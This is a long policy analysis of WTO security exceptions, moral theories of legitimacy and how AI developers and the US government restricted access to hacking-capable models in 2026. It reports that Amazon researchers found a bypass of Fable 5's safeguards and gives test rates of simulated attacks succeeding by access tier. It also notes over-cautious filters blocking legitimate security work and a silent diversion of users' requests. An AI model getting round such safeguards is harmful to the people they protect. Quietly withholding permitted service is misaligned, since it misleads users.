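GATT Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or goods that supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATS Article XIV bis repeats this exception for services and adds that members are to inform the WTO of such measures as fully as they can. Hrynkiv and Delimatsis (2020), in *Security exceptions under the GATS*, call the GATS exception a broad carve-out.

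Unlike Article XX, the security exceptions have no clause against arbitrary discrimination or disguised restrictions, as a WTO panel noted in a 2022 dispute over goods from Hong Kong. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* also observes that Article XXI covers when a member may act and does not dictate which measure it chooses. A government acting under Article XXI therefore does not have to choose the mildest restriction or treat all foreigners alike.

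For seventy years no panel ruled on what the exception means, until one heard a complaint by Ukraine against Russia. From January 2016, Russia made lorries and trains going from Ukraine to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus and use special seals and registration cards. From July, it banned many goods from crossing Russia on these routes. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security measures.

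In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that the words "which it considers" in Article XXI(b) let a state decide for itself whether a measure is necessary, but that a panel decides whether there is a war or an emergency. The panel reasoned that the three circumstances listed in the article are meant to limit the state's freedom, and that they would not do so if each state could declare them present.

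The drafting records supported this reading. In 1947 the American delegation debated whether each country should be the sole judge of its own exception. One delegate said it would be better "to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let countries escape it on "the simple pretext" of national security. The delegation voted for outside review.

The panel described an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. An economic or political dispute doesn't qualify unless it gives rise to military interests or interests in law and public order.

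A member generally defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and it must describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is real. The further the situation is from war, the more precise the description must be. The measure must also plausibly protect that interest, though a panel rejects it on this ground only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly have adopted it for that purpose.

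Russia won. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and the measures concerned the border between the two countries. Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel found that this partly explained the measures, but it saw the agreement and the conflict as connected and did not ask which motive was stronger.

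*Separating the political from the economic* (2021) criticises the panel, finding obvious economic motives for the transit bans and calling the plausibility test circular as the panel applied it. But the paper accepts that the ruling fits the legal design of the article. Under the plausibility test, a panel checks whether a government could have acted for security, so it can detect a careless pretext but will usually miss a well-prepared one.

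### Later rulings and the American reply

In 2020 another WTO panel accepted only part of a security defence by Saudi Arabia, which had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, citing terrorism and extremism. Meanwhile, a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was showing sports matches whose rights belonged to the Qatari company beIN. According to the panel's report, Qatar argued that Saudi Arabia's real aim was to build up its own media industry. The panel applied the plausibility test from the Russian case. NUFC Blog's *WTO Report on Saudi Piracy* (2020) reproduces its conclusion that Saudi Arabia could rely on security for measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not for its failure to prosecute beoutQ. Breaking off contact with Qataris might plausibly include keeping them away from Saudi lawyers, but tolerating a pirate did nothing to reduce contact and also hurt rights holders from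 other countries.

The United States lost two kinds of WTO case in December 2022. One concerned its duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The WTO (2022) panel found that the United States had not acted in time of war or other emergency. Kobayashi, in *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, explains that the panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. The other concerned an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as originating in China. The WTO (2022) panel held that the rule discriminated against Hong Kong and that the United States had not shown an emergency. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, interprets the ruling as requiring evidence of a breakdown in relations, and criticises the panel for not saying how long the breakdown must last.

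A dangerous AI model isn't in itself an emergency in international relations. A model that can break into networks might appear when the countries concerned are on good terms, so the United States would have to point to something else, such as its tension with China or a series of attacks by foreign states. The Hong Kong panel noted that the treaty refers to international relations in general, not only to relations between the two parties to the dispute. An emergency involving China might therefore support a measure that also affects Ghana, but the United States would have to explain how cutting off a Ghanaian hospital protects it from China.

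The American government rejects this line of rulings. It told the Hong Kong panel that security is "an inherently political and subjective judgment" for each member, according to USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021). In March 2026 it asked WTO members to adopt that view as the official reading of both agreements. Its proposal, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), would let each member decide what is necessary and whether an emergency exists, and a panel would only "note the invocation". International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares it with a proposal from the previous administration, so the position is not limited to one party.

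The American argument is partly practical. No government will withdraw a measure it believes it needs for its safety, so a ruling changes nothing and draws a trade body into political disputes. Three panellists in Geneva have no intelligence service and do not answer to the people who would suffer if they were wrong. Article XXI(a) also lets a state keep security information secret, so a panel may have to decide without the most important evidence.

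But the proposal would also give every other member the same freedom, so China could end a challenge to its own licences for AI models just by invoking security. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, argues that the text and context of the exception don't support the American reading, and all four panels have disagreed with that reading. The proposal was part of an ambitious American agenda at the WTO's ministerial conference that month. Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post MC14* (2026) reports that relatively little came of that agenda.

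### Does trade law cover hosted models?

All these exceptions matter only if a restriction breaks a trade rule in the first place. For hosted access, it may not.

Hosted access looks like a service, because a foreign company processes text for the hospital. GATS covers services supplied from one country into another, and the gambling case confirmed that this includes supply over the internet. Many WTO members have made commitments on data processing, which fairly describes what the provider does, although they negotiated those commitments without frontier models in mind.

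GATS requires each member to treat other members' services and service suppliers fairly, so it mainly stops the United States from shutting out a Ghanaian company that wants to sell services to Americans. This is a problem for Ghana because when the United States stops an American company from selling to Ghanaians, the supplier is American, and the main duties in GATS don't mention foreign customers. GATS also has no general ban on export restrictions.

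For goods, Article XI of GATT forbids most bans and quotas on exports, including those a government applies through licences. In 2014, China lost a WTO case over its export quotas on rare earths, which it had defended as a conservation measure. A hard drive containing a model's weights would be a good, and a licence requirement for exporting it would need to qualify for an exception under Article XX or XXI. It is unclear whether the same weights are a good when someone downloads them, because WTO members have discussed how to classify downloads since 1998 without agreeing.

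An excluded country might have one indirect claim. Suppose a Ghanaian software company uses an American model to provide a medical coding service to American clinics. If the United States cuts off that company but not its American competitors, it puts a foreign supplier at a disadvantage in the American market. If it exempts British companies but not Ghanaian ones, it may also break the rule that members treat all foreign suppliers equally. The argument is untested and would not help a hospital that only buys the service.

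A government that won would still have trouble enforcing the ruling. The losing side in a WTO dispute can appeal, and the ruling isn't binding until the appeal ends. But the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. An appeal now goes into what FXEmpire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* calls a "legal void". Members adopted the Russian report in April 2019, while the Appellate Body could still hear appeals (*Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*). Saudi Arabia appealed its case in July 2020, when no judges were available to hear it (antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). The United States announced appeals over the metals duties in January 2023 (*United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, 2023). It also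 kept the Hong Kong labels, and a spokesman said it would "not cede our judgment" on security to the WTO (Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*).

Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. Third World Network describes a patent dispute between the European Union and China in which such arbitrators told China to change its measures. Brazil and Singapore also belong to the arrangement, so either could get a final ruling against a Chinese restriction. The United States has not joined.

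Even a final ruling may do little for a small country. Antigua won its gambling case when the Appellate Body was still functioning, and the United States kept its restrictions. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by withholding $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual property. A country in Ghana's position would mainly gain a public finding, by people it did not appoint, that the stated reason was inadequate.

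### Moral tests

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), asked when bodies such as the WTO have the right to make rules for people in many countries. They thought justice was too demanding a standard, since people disagree about it and need working institutions in the meantime. They also thought the consent of states was too weak a standard, because poor states often can't realistically refuse and dictators don't represent their people.

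Their own standard first requires the continuing consent of democratic states. An institution must also respect the least controversial human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own stated procedures and goals. An institution that better meets these requirements has a stronger claim. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to check and dispute what it does.

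Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for global institutions, not national export offices. But an office in Washington that decides which model a Ghanaian hospital may use has some of the same power, without the consent of Ghana or any other foreign democracy. Two parts of the standard are particularly useful here. The first compares a restriction with its alternatives, so a ban looks bad if vetting would bring nearly the same safety with a far smaller burden. The second asks whether an institution pursues its stated goal, which an office created to prevent attacks has abandoned if it spends its time protecting sales. The standard also requires institutions to provide information, which is harder when the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

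Another principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of this in *After the Revolution?* (1970). The Ghanaian hospital is affected either way, because it loses a tool if the United States withholds the model and may face more attacks if the United States releases it.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a right to vote on it. If four men propose marriage to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but none of them gets a vote. An American company might make the same argument about decisions over its model. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), showed that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected, taken strictly, would give almost everyone in the world a vote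 on almost everything.

A narrower version gives a say only to people whom a government coerces. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce foreigners, so a state owes them a justification for its borders. David Miller replied that closing one country's border isn't coercion, because it prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them free to do many others. On Miller's view, an American restriction coerces nobody in Ghana as long as the hospital can use another model. That defence weakens if China restricts its models too, or if a rule still applies to the Ghanaian engineer at her job in San Francisco. A say need not mean a veto, and the shrimp ruling required only notice, a hearing and written reasons.

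In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges an act by whether it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This means comparing the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives. Scanlon does not let many small complaints together outweigh one very serious complaint. If withholding a model saves a patient in Ohio from dying during a cyberattack, slower report writing at a thousand foreign companies is not enough to reject the restriction. But a patient in Ghana who dies because a hospital lost its tools, or because its defenders lacked the model, has a complaint as strong as the Ohio patient's.

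Philosophers disagree about how to treat risk under this test. Before the attack, each patient in Ohio has a tiny chance of dying, and some followers of Scanlon would give each patient's complaint less weight for that reason. Others would consider the death that somebody will probably suffer. A government's estimate of the danger matters greatly on the first view and somewhat less on the second.

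Scanlon's principles must also be general. An American official who relies on the rule "a state may cut off foreigners without notice whenever it sees a danger" would have to accept it if China applied it to a model that American hospitals use.

### A government's duty to its own citizens

Many people would say these tests are too strict for a government, whose citizens pay its taxes, obey its laws and can vote it out. If it released a model out of fairness to foreigners and criminals then used the model to shut down its hospitals, it could hardly justify the release to patients by saying it had weighed everyone's interests equally. It must also act before the evidence is complete, and it knows its own networks and police better than those of 190 other states. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that full duties of justice hold only among people who live under the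 same government. On that view, the United States does not owe Ghana an equal share of American technology, just as it does not owe Ghana an equal share of its tax revenue.

Nagel still held that everyone is owed a minimal morality, which includes duties not to harm people and to relieve extreme need. Goodin had pointed out in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that states often have to treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may conscript its own people or divert a river to the disadvantage of its own farmers, but it may not do either to its neighbours. He explained the duty to citizens as a division of labour, like a hospital that assigns each patient to a doctor. The arrangement makes sense because it looks after patients in general, and it doesn't entitle a doctor to injure another doctor's patient.

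A government that puts its citizens first may therefore give them the model earlier, spend its money on their networks, and refuse to subsidise access for foreigners. But it may not use the model to break into Ghanaian hospitals while denying them the means to find their own security flaws. It should not lie about its reasons. Because it let the hospitals build their work on an American service, it should also give notice before cutting them off, unless the danger is too urgent. People disagree about whether the cut-off itself is a harm or only a refusal to help, but the case for harm is stronger when users have come to depend on the service with the government's approval.

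Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues proposed a more exact limit for COVID-19 vaccines in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021). They argued that a government could keep only the doses it needed to hold deaths among its residents below a crisis level, and should let the rest go to countries still in crisis. A government could likewise give its own defenders early access to a model until they had repaired the most dangerous flaws. Its claim to priority would be weaker than with vaccines, because a dose can protect only one person, while engineers in the United States and Ghana can use the same model on the same day and compete only when computing power is short.

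### A ban and a licence compared

Suppose a new model can attack hospital networks, and no open-weight model can do so nearly as well. A government considers two rules. A ban would let only the country's own nationals use the model, after the developer has checked who they are and what they want it for. A licence would let anyone in the world apply and pass the same checks, and would give refused applicants reasons and an appeal.

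The numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 attackers abroad and 50 at home who want the model, and the checks catch 80 per cent of each group. Under the licence, 20 foreign and 10 domestic attackers get through. Under the ban, a foreign attacker must also pass as a domestic customer. If half of the 20 manage it, 10 foreign and 10 domestic attackers get through, which is 10 fewer than under the licence.

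There are also 100,000 honest organisations abroad that want the model. The licence's checks wrongly reject 5 per cent of them, or 5,000, while the ban shuts out all 100,000. The ban shuts out 9,500 more honest organisations for each additional attacker it stops.

The licence doesn't do the job as well as the ban, so the ban may survive the third step of proportionality if the government insists on the extra safety. At the fourth step, the outcome then depends on how much damage ten more attackers would do. The ban is disproportionate if they would mostly steal payment data, but it may not be if one of them could shut down a country's power grid for a month. However, the government accepts ten attackers at home under either rule, and the worse a single attack would be, the harder it is to justify letting any customer, at home or abroad, have the model.

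| Test | Ban by nationality | Licence for vetted users anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Passes only if the extra attackers would do very great damage | Passes if the checks work reasonably well |
| General trade exceptions | Likely to fail as discrimination unless foreign users really pose a different risk | Likely to pass if applicants get equal treatment |
| Security exceptions, as panels read them | Needs an emergency and a plausible link to it | Needs the same, though the link is easier to show |
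| Security exceptions, as the United States reads them | Passes once the government invokes security | Passes once the government invokes security |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Weak, because a better alternative exists and foreigners can't contest the rule | Stronger, if foreign democracies accept it and outsiders can check it |
| A say for those affected | Fails, unless foreigners can at least object | Partly met by reasons and an appeal |
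| Scanlon | Open to rejection by foreigners whom the model would protect from serious harm | Harder to reject, unless the checks miss catastrophic attackers |
| Duty to citizens first | Permissible if it adds real safety at home and does not harm foreigners | Permissible, though some citizens may want more protection |

The trade-law rows assume that trade law applies at all, which for hosted access is doubtful.

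The best argument for the ban is that American police can arrest an attacker in Ohio but often can't arrest one abroad. This is a real difference in conditions that a trade panel would have to consider. But nationality is a poor measure of whether police can reach someone. They can reach a Ghanaian engineer in San Francisco more easily than an American who has moved to Moscow. A rule based on where the user is and whether the local police will cooperate would match the danger more closely. Ghana's access would then depend on what Ghana does, so its government could earn it.

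The licence can also be unfair in practice. If the forms require an American tax number, or if an application from Accra takes a year and one from Ohio takes a day, the hospital is no better off than under the ban. The judges in the shrimp case looked at how the United States had treated each country's applicants, and judging an AI licence fairly would require the same evidence about its applicants.

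## How do developers choose who may use a restricted model?

Anthropic, a private company, runs the closest thing so far to a licence for vetted users, a programme for its Mythos models. It started the programme in April 2026 as a list of partners it had picked. By October it had published conditions for entry, and security teams could apply.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an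 ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first. It also expected other developers to reach the same abilities soon, so it wanted defenders to start repairing software before attackers had an equivalent model. These reasons concern harm to everyone, but Anthropic added that the model's abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A reader in Accra could accept the rest of the announcement and still see no reason to want the United States and its allies to keep that lead.

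The announcement named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

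On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it made these estimates. Before getting access, each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

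The 100-million figure is a sensible way to share out a small number of places, since repairs to widely used software also protect people in countries without a partner. But it favours global software companies and the infrastructure of very large countries, because only about sixteen countries have more than 100 million inhabitants. Ghana has roughly 35 million, so no organisation that serves only Ghanaians could reach the figure, however much damage an attack on it would do. A small country's electricity company could get access only as one of the exceptions.

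Anthropic treated the list as far too short. It had about 200 partners in June, but it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best tools. It also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

### Who was left out

The first users of Mythos were almost all American, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. Who joined in June is less clear, because Anthropic's announcement named neither the new partners nor their countries. Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. It also cited a Financial Times report that the new members included Samsung, the payment-messaging network Swift, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

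India is the only one of the seven countries identified in these reports that is not a formal American ally. A small number of organisations there received access, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* describes them as undisclosed, so an Indian hospital can't find out whether its software supplier is one of them. Anthropic has not identified members' countries in its later announcements either, so outsiders can't work out which countries still have no member.

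A place on the reported list did not guarantee access. After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA use the model, but the two sides negotiated for months over the type and scope of access. The American order of 12 June, which restricted foreign use of Mythos, complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, by 10 September. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original model, according to a person familiar with the matter.

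The EU waited more than three months for access, even though it has about 450 million people and can regulate Anthropic's business in Europe. A small state has much less to bargain with.

### The rules since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with a parallel scheme that had removed some blocks on its less powerful models for security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides applicants into three tiers.

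| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None |

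For the lowest tier, an organisation must give its business registration number, prove the applicant's identity, protect its accounts with more than a password, and replace its access keys at least every seven days. The second tier also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and proof of experience in testing. Anthropic normally records how members use the models so it can look for misuse.

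A user's access tier greatly affects how much the safeguards block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt simulated attacks, 50 times at each level of access. Without membership, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and 34 succeeded.

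These rules are much closer to a fair licence than the April list was. The Ghanaian hospital's security team could apply for Defense Access without showing that an attack would affect 100 million people, and if Anthropic refused, the hospital could keep using the ordinary models. Small testing firms may find the second tier harder to enter, because the easiest proof to offer is a membership or accreditation of a kind more common in rich countries, though Anthropic accepts other evidence, such as two certified testers and a client reference.

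The top tier raises a more political problem, because Anthropic and the US government review every application for it together. A Brazilian company that tests power grids would have to let a foreign government help judge its application, and would have to explain which work it can't do with less access. A state that worries about American spying may find this unacceptable. The organisations that Anthropic picked for Project Glasswing in the spring moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used, so they kept their advantage over later applicants.

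### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has restricted particular functions more than whole models. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model with fewer blocks on security work. Ordinary customers could use GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5-Cyber went to a small group of vetted security teams.

OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission, which still had no access to Mythos. MLex's *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* reports that the offer covered the Commission's AI Office. Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the European companies already using GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote of "democratizing access"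 to defensive tools for "trusted actors", though OpenAI still decided who counted as trusted.

In September OpenAI followed the same plan with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated at the highest danger level on its own scale for hacking ability. It gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers and said before the release that access through a programme called Daybreak Blue would follow. The rest of the model went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ENISA already had access to Astra when it obtained Mythos 5.

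Restricting functions burdens ordinary users much less than withholding a whole model. Anthropic took a similar approach in June with Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to an older model. This approach works only as well as the safeguards that separate safe requests from dangerous ones, and cautious safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that some legitimate security tasks would be diverted from Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

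### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic restricts Chinese-owned companies' access to its models regardless of how they intend to use them. Its terms already barred customers in China and some other places, but Chinese companies were using its models through subsidiaries abroad. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any organisation controlled from a barred region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes every company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major American AI company.

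Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the restrictions mainly on the grounds that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the "personal preferences" of the people who work there. Anthropic feared that subsidiaries would use its models to build tools for China's military, or distil the models to speed up Chinese AI development. It also objected that the subsidiaries could compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, which is more a commercial and political concern than a safety one.

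If a Chinese health-care company bought 60 per cent of the hospital in Ghana, the hospital would lose access, even though the same doctors would be using the same tool on the same kind of notes. A locally owned firm that secretly sells hacking services would keep its account until Anthropic caught it. The rule restricts customers based on the nationality of their owners, whether or not their conduct is harmful.

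Anthropic can reply that a customer's good conduct today proves little if a government can order it to behave differently tomorrow. This argument is serious, and ownership is also easier to check than intentions. But it is strongest for customers who could pass on something valuable. A hospital that sends notes to a hosted model never holds the weights. It could lend its account to others or collect outputs for distillation, but limiting how many requests it can make would reduce both risks. Such limits work less well against a company that spreads its requests over thousands of false accounts, so a stricter rule for large technology groups is easier to defend than one for every hospital and shop with a Chinese owner.

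The argument about compulsion also applies to the United States, whose surveillance law can require American companies to hand over foreigners' communications. A Ghanaian official who accepted Anthropic's argument would have a similar reason to keep patients' notes away from the company.

The company stated its political aim openly, writing that responsible AI companies should ensure that the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". Like the American export agency's remark about AI dominance, this statement is credible but gives states that are not US allies little reason to accept the rule.

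### Should a private company decide?

A developer can restrict a model before any government understands it. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it in April. The US government ordered a federal screening process for selected models on 2 June, and ten days later it restricted foreign access in a way that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for all users. By comparison, Anthropic's own restriction was quick and fairly precise. The people who trained the model knew what it could do, and they could later loosen the limits one task at a time.

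The partners used their access to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from Anthropic's survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. But Anthropic had said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slowest part of the work. When it launched free security scans for open-source projects in October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Those scans may help excluded countries more than a few extra memberships would, because people everywhere use open-source software.

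A company's judgement of danger is harder to trust when it profits from a reputation for building powerful models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing" days before OpenAI began its own restricted release, according to Machine Herald (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has a similar interest. It regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of income, Fortune (2026) reported on the day OpenAI announced the limits on Astra. Scarcity can make such a product more attractive, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos.

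British government testers confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and a company that withholds its best model from most customers gives up sales. Suspicion that the restriction was marketing does not show that the danger was invented. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more in its choice of partners. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were on the April list, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Any sensible list would have included them, because so much of the world's software and hardware depends on them. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it would have treated a rival's investors the same way.

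Applicants also have no independent body to complain to. Under the October rules, an organisation that Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. The rules do not provide for written reasons or a hearing, which the trade judges in the shrimp case expected even from a government with a good cause. Public pressure can sometimes have the same effect as an appeal, but a small foreign hospital could not count on attracting enough attention. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the diversion visible, as Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts.

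The same essay warns that private control over access concentrates power in a few companies and sets a precedent that less scrupulous ones could exploit. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. This concession is reasonable, since in April Anthropic faced a new danger with no tested safeguards and no public authority ready to choose the partners, and somebody had to choose quickly. That emergency explains a hurried first list, but not why the members' countries should remain unknown six months later or why nobody outside the company can review a refusal.

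Anthropic, a private company, chose the partners, so it also influenced which countries could repair their systems first. It consulted the US government before the June expansion, but its account gives no sign that countries without members had any say. In April it had suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over the work, and such a body could have included those countries. The October rules instead give the US government a role in choosing top-tier members.

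Competition between developers offers some protection, since the European Commission could turn to OpenAI while Anthropic kept it waiting. But OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to serve a market of 450 million people, and it has less reason to compete for Ghana. Both companies must also obey American law, so a US government order could block access to both companies' models at once.

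## Why did the United States cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026?

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreigners anywhere in the world from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a government licence. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the order eighteen days later without publishing the evidence behind it. Most of what outsiders know comes from a leaked copy of the letter, posts on X, press reports quoting unnamed officials, and Anthropic itself, which had an interest in defending its product.

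### From the launch to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most hacking-related requests, while Mythos 5 blocked fewer requests and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave either model to any "foreign person", which covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the requirement, which would last "until further notice".

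Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. If the hospital in Ghana had moved its discharge letters to Fable 5 that week, its requests would have started failing overnight, but its engineers could have gone back to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos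 sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity.

Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with an extra filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the reported bypass of the safeguards more than 99 per cent of the time, but acknowledges that it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

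### Two accounts of the flaw

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the warning to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's side on X. Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in a longer account dated 30 June.

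| Point in dispute | Sacks's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | A grave bypass that could make the model work as a cyber weapon | A narrow bypass that exposed a few minor software flaws, all previously known |
| The added danger | Serious enough to take the model off the market | None, because other public models find the same flaws |
| Before the order | Officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and he refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a possible bypass |
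| The order | A last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety | A misunderstanding, and a standard that would halt all new releases |

The second row is the easiest to check. When Anthropic tested other models on the software in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could use one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the marginal risk of the examples in the report was close to zero, and no American order could have kept Kimi K2.7 from foreign attackers.

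Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it has some support from people without the same interest. Katie Moussouris, an authority on software vulnerabilities who read Amazon's paper, argued that the techniques mainly helped defenders and that blocking them would make the model less useful for defence, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. Some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities, according to the New York Times, as cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*.

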